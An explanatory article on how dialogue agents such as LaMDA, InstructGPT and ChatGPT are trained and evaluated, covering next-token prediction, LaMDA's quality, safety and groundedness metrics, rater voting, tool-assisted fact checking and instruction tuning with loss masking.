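# What makes dialogue agents useful: instruction tuning, grounding and evaluation

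## What a dialogue agent is and what people want from it

A dialogue agent is a language model that developers have trained to converse with people and help with their requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude is another. People type in homework, contracts, broken code or medical worries and get a reply in ordinary prose. The underlying language model estimates which piece of text comes next after the text it has received. That task is much narrower than helping someone, so developers have to turn a text predictor into a helpful agent.

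### How a model writes a reply

A model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a comma. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google cut 1.56 trillion words of web pages and public conversations into 2.81 trillion tokens, using a vocabulary of 32,000. In pre-training, the model works through text like this and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

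To write, the software runs the same predictor forward. It picks one token, usually at random from among the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on a text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

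Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply, and the context is all the text the model receives before it starts to write.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) names two things a language model needs to hold a conversation, a system that alternates the model's text with the user's and a prompt that sets the scene and supplies some sample dialogue. Each message, from either side, is a turn. For DeepMind's agent Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, joined the prompt, the conversation so far and the name of the next speaker into one text, which the model then continued. The model writes the turn of whichever speaker is named at the end, so it can write the user's turns as well as the agent's. The Anthropic models that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory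 for Alignment* finish a reply by starting to write the label for the human's next line, and the software stops the model when that label appears.

The model carries nothing over between turns, so at the next turn it receives the prompt, the first question and the first answer again, along with the new question. In one conversation about the International Space Station, a user asked Sparrow "What do they do up there?", and the agent could work out that "they" were the astronauts because the earlier turns were in the context. Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, received at most seven turns, so it could not use anything older.

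### Why a good predictor can be a poor assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, a pre-trained OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, a few lines of Python and asked what the list C in the code was for. GPT-3 wrote four lettered options: to store the value of C[0], C[1], C[i] or C[i − 1]. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since questions about code snippets often come from exams, where the options come next, but it is useless as an answer. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

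Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to make the point, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the question about the code roughly half the time. So the model had some ability to answer, but users could not rely on it to do so. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out the user's task. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at the company, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might talk about gravity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

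A prompt can make a language model act more like an assistant without further training. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a good assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the real conversation. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations contained a refusal. But a model that imitates an honest assistant can still imply that it has abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight.

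The other remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it explained that trainers had written conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and had ranked alternative replies from the model by quality. People who judge replies this way are called raters. Some are crowdworkers and others are experts, and developers use raters to train and test agents.

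Fine-tuning does not make a model truthful by itself. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, their fine-tuned version of GPT-3, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It gave a fluent, carefully hedged answer that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, though no such experts exist. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, a plausible statement that the model's sources or knowledge do not support. GPT-3's multiple-choice options look wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the subject would have no warning that a fluent answer like this one is false.

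### From chatbots to assistants

The first systems in this line aimed at conversation for its own sake. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of social media conversation. They tested it partly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, which contained 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns. Raters marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation so far. The second question was necessary because a dummy program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement made sense 70% of the time.

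When people chatted freely with Meena, its full version averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for humans. Versions that predicted text better also scored higher, and Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that better prediction might be enough to reach the human level. That was a fair inference for these two scores, but neither measured whether a reply was useful to the person who got it.

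At Facebook, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, argued that a good chatbot depends on more than model size. They trained BlenderBot on data that blended several conversational skills, including knowledge, empathy and a consistent personality. It did well when people judged how engaging and how human it seemed. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) reports that BlenderBot still echoed the user's remarks, forgot earlier parts of the conversation and gave incorrect information. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, tried to fix the last two problems by adding a long-term memory and internet access, and let the public use the 175-billion-parameter model on a web page.

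Google's LaMDA, also from 2022, had up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues found that size alone improved its conversation but did much less for safety or groundedness, the degree to which an identified source supports a reply's factual claims. Sparrow searched the web for evidence and had 23 written rules to follow. InstructGPT was designed to follow the user's instructions rather than to chat well.

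OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applying InstructGPT's training method to conversation. In the launch announcement, it compared the two models' answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered the question as a hypothetical. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers, was too wordy, and usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.

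By 2026 dialogue agents had become general assistants for writing, advice, search, programming and pictures. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 relaying a Bloomberg report, gives OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT users as more than 1.2 billion a week, over 100 million of them paying. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users in February.

### One aim, several yardsticks

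A few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, set five of these systems side by side. Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023) uses InstructGPT as a stand-in for ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not documented. It lists what each developer evaluated:

| System | Developer | Parameters | Criteria of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
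| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Quality (sensible, specific, interesting); safety, including bias; groundedness |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | 175 billion | Quality (engaging, uses knowledge); safety (toxicity, bias) |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | 70 billion | Helpful, harmless, correct; evidence from the web; rule violations; bias and stereotypes; trustworthiness |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | 175 billion | Helpful, harmless, truthful; bias |
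| Assistant | Anthropic | 52 billion | Helpful, harmless, honest; bias |

The survey finds that all five systems share one goal, which is to follow a user's instructions, such as a request for a poem. This describes LaMDA only loosely, because its quality data came from crowdworkers chatting about any topic they liked. The developers also disagreed about what counts as following an instruction well. Bias is the only item that appears in every row of the table. A lively reply could gain marks for interest at Google or engagingness at Meta that it would not gain at DeepMind, where raters could check the agent's claims against web evidence. The published scores measured different things, so they could not be used to rank the five systems.

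Three of the rows nearly agree, and all three draw on Askell and colleagues, who define an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for details it needs. Ideally, it also suggests an alternative to a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language, the low-level code of a processor. A harmless system avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harm varies with the culture, the user and the situation.

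Honesty has the most exacting definition. The system should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also be accurate about its own abilities and knowledge, which takes more than imitating a humble expert. Glaese and colleagues borrowed the triad for Sparrow but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods did not address honesty directly. A correct answer is not honest if the model made a lucky guess and stated it with full confidence, and an honest, well-calibrated estimate can still be wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on Anthropic's own assistant, kept "honest" and conceded that its techniques were "just scratching the surface" of the problem.

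Askell and colleagues considered a fourth word, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as the person meant them. They left it out, although it is close to the aim Hugging Face found everywhere. They chose the other three words partly for being easy to remember, and expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between the three.

### What people ask for

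OpenAI's study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations found that the largest category was practical guidance, such as how-to advice, at 28.3%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. By June 2025, 73% of conversations were unrelated to work. The mix varies considerably with whose conversations are counted. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that practical guidance made up 14.7% of its Australian sample, compared with 28.8% of OpenAI's global data. The mix also changes over time. After a new image generator arrived in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people bring a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time.

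Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that a version of Claude conducted in December 2025 with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The largest group (18.8%) wanted AI to handle routine tasks so they could do better work. Others wanted personal growth (13.7%) or help managing their daily lives (13.5%). The most common worry was unreliability (26.7%), which includes hallucinations and fake citations. One Brazilian respondent had to take photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong. The respondents were volunteers from one company's customers, and Claude categorized their answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is still notable that regular users worried about reliability more often than about jobs (22.3%).

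People also take serious matters to these systems. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that users mostly treat ChatGPT as an assistant or an advisor. When they treat it as an advisor, the most frequent topic is health, at 20.8%, ahead of finance at 15.7%.

Suppose a woman writes late at night that her doctor has found a lump, that the biopsy is on Thursday, and that she just wants to hear it is nothing. An agent that followed her instruction would tell her it is nothing. That would be dishonest, because nobody will know before the biopsy, and a calibrated answer has to allow for a significant chance of cancer. Avoiding harm is also hard, because a bare probability may frighten her badly and false reassurance may lead her to cancel the appointment.

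Askell and colleagues would call this conflict superficial. If being harmed is never in a person's best interest, and withholding something that is in her best interest always harms her, then being helpful and being harmless are the same thing, and honesty is part of it because people value honesty. On this view, the real conflicts arise between people, as when one person wants help with a bomb to use against others. The conclusion follows from the premises, and it suggests a decent reply, which would say that only the biopsy can settle the question, explain what will happen on Thursday, and ask what worries the patient most tonight.

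But it leaves the difficult part, deciding what is in someone's "best interest", unresolved, and the people who train a model have a limited ability to judge that. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's raters did not know the circumstances in which anyone would read a given reply. The woman knows her own circumstances, but she might well pick the comforting falsehood if someone asked her at midnight to choose between two replies. So which properties should count as help, how does training produce them, and how can anyone tell whether it has?

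## How LaMDA turned quality, safety and groundedness into numbers

Google's LaMDA is a good case study because its developers recorded nearly every step in turning vague aims, such as safety, into percentages. They defined each metric, collected human ratings, trained the model on those ratings, and had raters score the result. The model, which Thoppilan and colleagues described in 2022, has been superseded, but its vocabulary is still used. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA, and in *An important next step on our AI journey* it promised a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness". Raters in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) still marked replies as sensible, specific or interesting.

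### Three questions about quality

LaMDA's quality score is the average of three percentages, and the first two come from Meena. A rater reads a short conversation between A and B and judges B's last reply.

The first percentage, sensibleness, is the share of replies that make sense in context. Raters must answer no if anything in a reply seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, or if they are in doubt. A reply that contradicts an earlier turn also fails. The single yes-or-no rating therefore combines coherence, consistency and some factual accuracy.

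If sensibleness is the only metric, an agent can score well by giving vague replies. Adiwardana and colleagues compared DialoGPT, a neural chatbot with 762 million parameters, with their dummy program, which replied with "I don't know" and "ok". The dummy program scored 70% on sensibleness, while DialoGPT scored 62%.

Specificity, the second percentage, is the share of replies that relate closely to the conversation they appear in. If someone says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" scores 0 because it would fit many other conversations, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. None of the dummy's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two percentages gives 35% for the dummy and 51% for DialoGPT, which correctly ranks DialoGPT higher.

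Raters find specificity harder to judge than sensibleness. In Meena's tests, they agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues had tried other questions in pilot studies but dropped them because they added no information and the more subjective ones lowered agreement further.

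Thoppilan and colleagues added a third question, about interestingness, because better models had begun to give replies that were sensible and specific but still poor. Asked how to throw a ball, for example, a model might reply that you pick it up and then throw it. A better answer describes the grip and the swing of the arm. Raters mark a reply as interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is unexpected, witty or insightful.

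The ball example doesn't fit the interestingness label well. The second answer is better mainly because a person could use it to throw a ball, and usefulness is not one of the criteria. A correct train time would probably not be rated interesting, although it may be exactly what the user needs.

The three questions are nested, so a reply that does not make sense automatically counts as neither specific nor interesting, and a reply that is not specific cannot count as interesting. This prevents a model from gaining points for vivid replies that make no sense.

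### Safety as a list of rules

A reply can pass all three quality questions and still be dangerous. For safety, the team used Google's published AI principles to write a list of things LaMDA's replies should never do. Its three parts cover risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups of people, and harmful misinformation along with opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. The list rules out slurs, instructions for violence, health claims (including medical advice), and financial advice on matters such as investments, taxes and loans.

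Health and finance are among the subjects people most often want a dialogue agent's advice on. An agent that strictly followed the safety list could tell the woman waiting for her biopsy very little. In one published conversation, LaMDA gave a user the current price of Ford shares but declined to say whether to buy them, even when the user insisted. That response was safe according to the list, and probably wise for a model of that time, but the metric doesn't measure what the user lost by not getting advice.

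The published examples also show how hard it is to tell which reply is safer. Thoppilan and colleagues present pairs of replies to illustrate the effect of safety training, and concede that some of the fine-tuned replies are still problematic. In one pair, a user wrote of feeling depressed and asked what to do. The pre-trained model suggested a shower, a walk or a book, then calling a friend, then seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model suggested a stand-up comedy show, after which "you will forget about it". The pre-trained model's reply looks better, since it at least mentions a professional.

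A reply scores 1 if it breaks none of the rules and 0 otherwise, and the safety score is the percentage of replies that score 1. Thoppilan and colleagues call this single number a key limitation. It does not distinguish kinds of harm or give worse ones more weight, so a shocking swear word lowers the score as much as instructions for an assault. They also acknowledge that rating one reply at a time misses delayed harms, such as a user slowly coming to depend on the agent. They add that they wrote the rules for American society and that other cultures may set different limits.

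### Which claims can a source support?

The groundedness metrics deal with replies that sound plausible and are false. Suppose a model writes N replies. C of them make a claim about the external world, and for S of those C replies, authoritative sources support the claims. Then:

groundedness = S / C

informativeness = S / N

Suppose 60 out of 100 replies make claims about the world, and sources support 45 of those 60. Groundedness is 45/60, or 75%, and informativeness is 45/100, or 45%. The other 40 replies, such as "That's a great idea", affect only informativeness.

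Each metric guards against a weakness in the other. A model that made a single well-supported claim in 100 replies would have perfect groundedness and 1% informativeness. A model that put a claim in every reply could reach 60% informativeness even if 40 replies in 100 were unsupported. The two are linked by a simple identity:

informativeness = groundedness × (C / N)

Here C / N is the share of replies that make a claim at all.

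Among replies that make explicit claims, citation accuracy is the percentage that cite the URLs of their sources. It excludes replies about well-known facts, such as "horses have four legs". If 10 of the 60 replies above state only well-known facts and 30 of the other 50 cite a source, citation accuracy is 60%.

Despite its name, this last metric mostly measures whether a reply includes a citation. One user asked LaMDA how many apples are left if someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371. LaMDA answered 6 and linked to a page on Brainly, a homework site. The correct answer is 166,253, and the link doesn't make the reply more accurate.

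A grounded reply can still be false, because an authoritative source can be wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a source at least lets the user judge how far to trust a reply. Their raters departed slightly from the definition of groundedness by looking up each claim with a search tool and marking whether the reply was factually correct, based on the general consensus of the results. This is closer to fact-checking than to many later groundedness tests, which compare a reply with the document behind it.

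The definition also exempts claims that a model makes about an invented persona, so LaMDA could say that it baked three cakes last week without needing a source. This makes sense for a chatbot that plays characters. But Askell and colleagues' standard of honesty includes accuracy about the system itself, and by that standard the metric ignores a false statement.

### Ratings, votes and test sets

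To teach the model these distinctions, Google paid crowdworkers to talk to LaMDA and label its responses. The data was less than 0.001% of the size of the pre-training text.

| Aim | Training conversations | What people added | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 6,400 | Labels for sensible, specific and interesting | 1,477 conversation openings from Meena's benchmark |
| Safety | 8,000, with 48,000 turns | Labels for breaches of each rule | 1,458 turns from conversations meant to provoke unsafe replies |
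| Groundedness | 4,000, with 40,000 turns | Search queries and corrected replies | 784 turns from conversations on many topics |

The paper reports 121,000 turns of quality data in the text but 61,000 in a table. Only the larger figure fits the 6,400 conversations collected, since each had to last 14 to 30 turns and together they must contain at least 89,600 turns. The table may count only LaMDA's side of each conversation, because its figure is almost exactly half the one in the text. The paper does not explain the difference.

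For the safety data, crowdworkers and volunteers talked with LaMDA while no safety filter was running. Some conversations were ordinary, some were on sensitive topics, and in others people tried to make LaMDA break the rules. Raters then labelled 48,348 of LaMDA's replies and found 41,810 of them safe, so about one in seven broke a rule.

The groundedness data took crowdworkers more work to produce. Some steered conversations towards questions of fact, and others went through records of earlier conversations. When a reply contained a claim that needed checking, they searched for evidence, wrote down their queries, and rewrote the reply to match what they found, with a link if the evidence came from the open web. The model could then learn from the whole procedure. Another 9,000 turns had labels showing whether the model's own queries and corrections were right.

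Google turned the individual opinions into labels by vote. Five raters judged each reply for quality, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three answered yes. Three raters judged safety, and a reply passed only if, for each rule, at least two answered that it did not break the rule. An answer of "maybe" counted against the reply for both quality and safety. Three raters judged each reply in the groundedness test, and the majority decided.

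Voting gives every reply a clear label but hides how much the raters disagreed. A reply that three raters found sensible and two found absurd gets the same label as one that all five found sensible. Because safety votes are counted separately for each rule, a reply can also count as safe when most raters thought it unsafe. If one of three raters marks a reply as harmful, a second marks it as biased and the third sees nothing wrong, each rule has only one vote against the reply, so it counts as safe.

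Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement between their raters. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues later had more than 100 people rate each of 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety data. The majority disagreed with Google's safety expert on 34% of the conversations.

### One model that writes and rates

The same model that generates LaMDA's replies also rates them. A language model can predict any text, including a rating, so Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA on two kinds of example. The first kind was a conversation followed by a good reply, and the model learned to predict the reply. The second kind was a conversation, a reply, the name of a property and a rating of 1 or 0, and the model learned to predict only the rating. One such example might contain the message "What's up?", the reply "not much", the word "interesting" and a 0.

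To rate a new reply, the software adds the name of a property after it and reads the probability that the model assigns to the digit 1. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply during generation, so each rating takes only a few more tokens. Many later systems use a separate reward model to rate replies instead.

At each turn, LaMDA then goes through these steps:

1. It writes several candidate replies to the conversation so far.
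2. It predicts a safety rating for each, and the software discards those below a threshold.
3. It predicts the three quality ratings for the rest.
4. The software ranks them by 3P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and the best one becomes the draft reply.

The weight of three has a large effect. Here are three possible replies to "I love Eurovision", with probabilities invented for the purpose:

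| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Equal weights | LaMDA's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Me too." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.68 | 3.54 |
| "I won it twice, as a dolphin." | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 2.95 |

The dolphin reply ranks first with equal weights but last with LaMDA's, behind even the bland "Me too". LaMDA's weights put the ordinary specific reply first. Thoppilan and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well in practice, and did not derive them from a theory of conversation.

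Safety is a threshold, not a term in the sum, so a candidate's wit cannot make up for a low safety rating. Developers can adjust the threshold to suit the application. For example, a homework tutor might need a stricter one than a tool for novelists.

Google also used the ratings to select training data. It ran the rater, which had been trained on human labels for tens of thousands of turns, over 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pre-training data. Google then fine-tuned the model to write replies like the 800,000 turns that were rated safe and high quality. LaMDA thus learned to write better candidates as well as to choose between them.

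### How a draft gets checked

The draft reply may still contain invented facts, so LaMDA has a second stage that can look things up. Thoppilan and colleagues gave it a calculator, a translator and a search system. Each tool takes a piece of text and returns a list of results. The calculator returns 7856 for "135+7721", and the search system returns 35 for a question about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age.

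The model learned two tasks from the crowdworkers' corrections. The first is to read the conversation and the draft and write a query for the tools. The second is to read the result as well, and write either a corrected reply or another query. The first word of the model's output names the recipient. If that is the tools, the software runs the query and adds the result to the context. If it is the user, the software delivers the reply. This repeats until the model replies to the user, up to a fixed limit (four in the example below).

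One of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. LaMDA's draft answer praised them and added that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That claim is almost certainly false, though it sounds reasonable. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Miró's career ran from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s.

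LaMDA then sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returned a passage from an Australian gallery's website about how Gascoigne began exhibiting late in life. LaMDA sent the same query again and received the next result, which described her earlier practice of ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement. Neither passage mentioned an influence on Miró. The final reply left Miró out, called the course of Gascoigne's life inspiring, and mentioned her flower arranging, with a link to the gallery.

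LaMDA dropped the claim about Miró because the search results contained no evidence for it, not because they disproved it. That is a sensible policy for a system that cannot easily reason about dates. But the researcher had asked for an opinion of the sculptures, and the draft gave one. The final reply had a source for its fact but no longer described the sculptures. A rater scoring groundedness would prefer the final reply, while the researcher might reasonably have wanted the draft with the error removed.

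### What size changed and what training changed

To separate the effect of size from the effect of fine-tuning, Thoppilan and colleagues tested models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. They also tested the largest one at a halfway stage, with the quality and safety training but without search. These are the main results, in percent:

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
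| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Quality and safety training only, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

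Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that size alone helped quality more than safety because a pre-trained model learns to reproduce its source text, which contains both safe and unsafe material, and a bigger model reproduces it better. This is plausible, but their numbers support the contrast only weakly. A model almost 70 times larger gained only 3.2 points on safety, 3.6 on sensibleness and 3.3 on specificity. It gained more on groundedness (12.9 points) and informativeness (12.1), perhaps because a bigger model can memorize more uncommon facts.

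Fine-tuning helped far more than increasing model size. In the largest model, it raised sensibleness from 80.2% to 92.3% and specificity from 49.8% to 79%, and cut unsafe replies from 12% to under 5%. Even the smallest fine-tuned model beat the largest pre-trained one on safety and every quality measure, though it scored lower on groundedness, at 53% compared with 57.9%. Labels from a few thousand conversations could evidently make up for a huge difference in size in replying sensibly and avoiding offence, but less so in getting facts right.

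Fine-tuning raised the largest model's groundedness by 15.3 points, to 73.2%. The first 10 points came before LaMDA could search. One likely reason is that the quality raters had to reject factually wrong replies, so the quality ranking already favoured accurate candidates. Search then added 5.3 points. With 784 test replies, each groundedness figure has a sampling error of nearly two points, so search probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

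Search had a bigger effect on informativeness, which rose by 11.8 points. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any factual claim, which was about 71% for the pre-trained model, 74% after the quality and safety training, and 85% for the full LaMDA. So groundedness rose even though LaMDA made factual claims more often. Still, more than a quarter of its replies with claims lacked support, and only 65% of the replies that needed a citation had one.

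Thoppilan and colleagues made the safety and groundedness tests especially difficult, so the 4.8% of unsafe replies is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would have seen one. But most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems rather than rare ones, so the tests could be missing a rare but severe failure.

The quality test has a different gap. Its conversations have at most three turns, so it will rarely catch contradictions that emerge later. In one longer conversation, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon. LaMDA correctly answered that he never did, and repeated this when asked again, but a few turns later it stated that he had brought back rock samples from the Moon.

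Thoppilan and colleagues also compared LaMDA with crowdworkers who wrote their own replies to the test conversations. LaMDA scored higher on interestingness and came close on some other measures, but remained well behind on safety and groundedness. It was more informative than crowdworkers without a search tool, but much less informative than those who had one. The researchers warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, because they had little training and no reward for writing well, and interesting replies are hard to write for a small fee. The comparison therefore doesn't show how LaMDA would do against a knowledgeable friend or a professional.

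The results are also somewhat circular, because LaMDA chose its replies by predicting how raters would answer questions about them, and raters then answered the same questions in the test. The improvement is real, since the test conversations were new and people scored the replies, but it confirms only that the model had learned the raters' criteria. If interestingness is a poor measure of answer quality, higher interestingness scores will not reveal that.

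### Mount Everest and the measure of help

Thoppilan and colleagues came closest to measuring usefulness in a smaller experiment, where LaMDA either recommended music or taught people about Mount Everest while speaking as the mountain. They prepared it for the Everest role only by starting the context with a greeting in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest.

The LaMDA paper uses two more metrics for two agents that are each given a role. A reply is helpful if the user has checked it with a search tool, found it correct, and considers it useful. It is role-consistent if it looks like something an agent in that role would say. Crowdworkers talked with both agents and with pre-trained versions given the same preparation, producing 600 turns in total. Other crowdworkers labelled the replies.

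| Agent | Helpful | Role-consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everest, pre-trained | 18% | 85% |
| Everest, LaMDA | 65% | 91% |
| Music, pre-trained | 31% | 84% |
| Music, LaMDA | 57% | 89% |

The pre-trained models were already good at staying in character. When a user asked one playing Mount Everest how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably not worthy of such information yet. This reply stayed in character well but didn't give the height. LaMDA, playing the same role, answered that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level.

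Even so, when LaMDA played Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. The music agent recommended no music in about 9% of its replies and gave a broken link in about 7%.

Helpfulness is the LaMDA metric closest to what people want from a dialogue agent, but Google did not use it as a training label. It rose as a side effect of training the model to give sensible, safe and well-sourced replies. None of the training labels recorded whether a reply did what the user had asked, so the experiment does not show how much more helpful a model could become if it were trained directly to do this.

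## Instruction tuning: teaching a model to do what it is asked

Unlike LaMDA's training, instruction tuning directly trains a model to do what the user asks. Developers collect many written requests, pair each with a good response, and fine-tune a pre-trained model to produce those responses. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs its developers want.

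### Where the examples come from

An instruction-tuning example has up to three parts. The instruction states the task, such as "Translate this sentence into German". The input is the material to work on, in this case the sentence, and the output is the response the model should learn to give. Hugging Face notes that the input is optional, since a request for a poem needs none, and that one instruction can go with many inputs and outputs. Pairing one translation instruction with 500 sentences makes 500 examples but teaches only one task, so developers need a variety of instructions as well as many examples.

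Some examples come from datasets that researchers had already built for tasks such as classifying film reviews. A template turns each item into a request, so a review labelled "positive" becomes a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, with "yes" as the output. Google's FLAN (2021) fine-tuned a pre-trained version of LaMDA on more than 60 datasets recast this way, and the model improved even at kinds of task left out of the training. T0 (2021) used the same approach. For Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), a large group of contributors wrote instructions for 1,616 tasks, and InstructDial (2022) recast 59 dialogue datasets into 48 tasks. People had already checked most of the answers in such datasets, but the answers are often only a word or two long, and few users ask a chatbot to do tasks such as classifying film reviews.

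Human demonstrations are closer to what users want. For InstructGPT, people wrote the replies a good assistant would give, producing a training set of about 12,700 examples. Writing demonstrations by hand is slow and expensive, so Self-Instruct (2022) had a language model do most of the writing. It started with 175 tasks written by people and prompted the model with a few of them at a time to generate new instructions, inputs and outputs. It then added the new tasks to the pool of examples for later prompts. The resulting dataset had about 52,000 instructions generated by GPT-3 and included some of the model's mistakes.

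The fourth source is real chats. WildChat (2024) contains a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. It shows what users type, but the replies are only as good as the model that wrote them, so developers often keep the users' messages but replace the replies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how the team replaced replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from the newer GPT-4.1. The team also removed many bare greetings and many requests for images, which Olmo 3 cannot make.

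Developers now combine these sources. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes taking opening questions from real chats, sampling several replies from another company's model, and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. A language model then played the user and continued the conversation.

### A conversation as one text

Before training, software converts each conversation into a single text using a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model whose template has separate markers for system, developer, user and assistant messages, and for the model's private reasoning and tool use.

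Suppose a conversation has a system message, which gives the model standing instructions, and then two questions with their answers. The template puts these pieces in order, and the training program scores only some of them:

| Piece of the text, in order | Scored? |
| --- | --- |
| System message "Answer in one word.", with its markers | No |
| Question about the capital of Australia, with its markers | No |
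| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| "Canberra" and the marker that closes the turn | Yes |
| Follow-up question "And of Canada?", with its markers | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| "Ottawa" and the marker that closes the turn | Yes |

The score is called the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make it smaller:

loss = − Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over every i in A

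Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the whole text, and A is the set of positions of the assistant's tokens. Leaving the other positions out of the sum is called loss masking.

Suppose each word in the example is one token, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Ottawa" 0.8, and the two closing markers 0.9 and 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.51 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05, or 0.89. If the model had given "Sydney" a higher probability and "Canberra" only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.68.

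The masked tokens still matter, because every probability depends on all the text before it. But if the program scored the user's tokens too, it would train the model to write users' questions, complete with typing errors. The program scores the closing marker so that the model learns when to stop, but not the opening marker, because the software adds that when the agent is in use.

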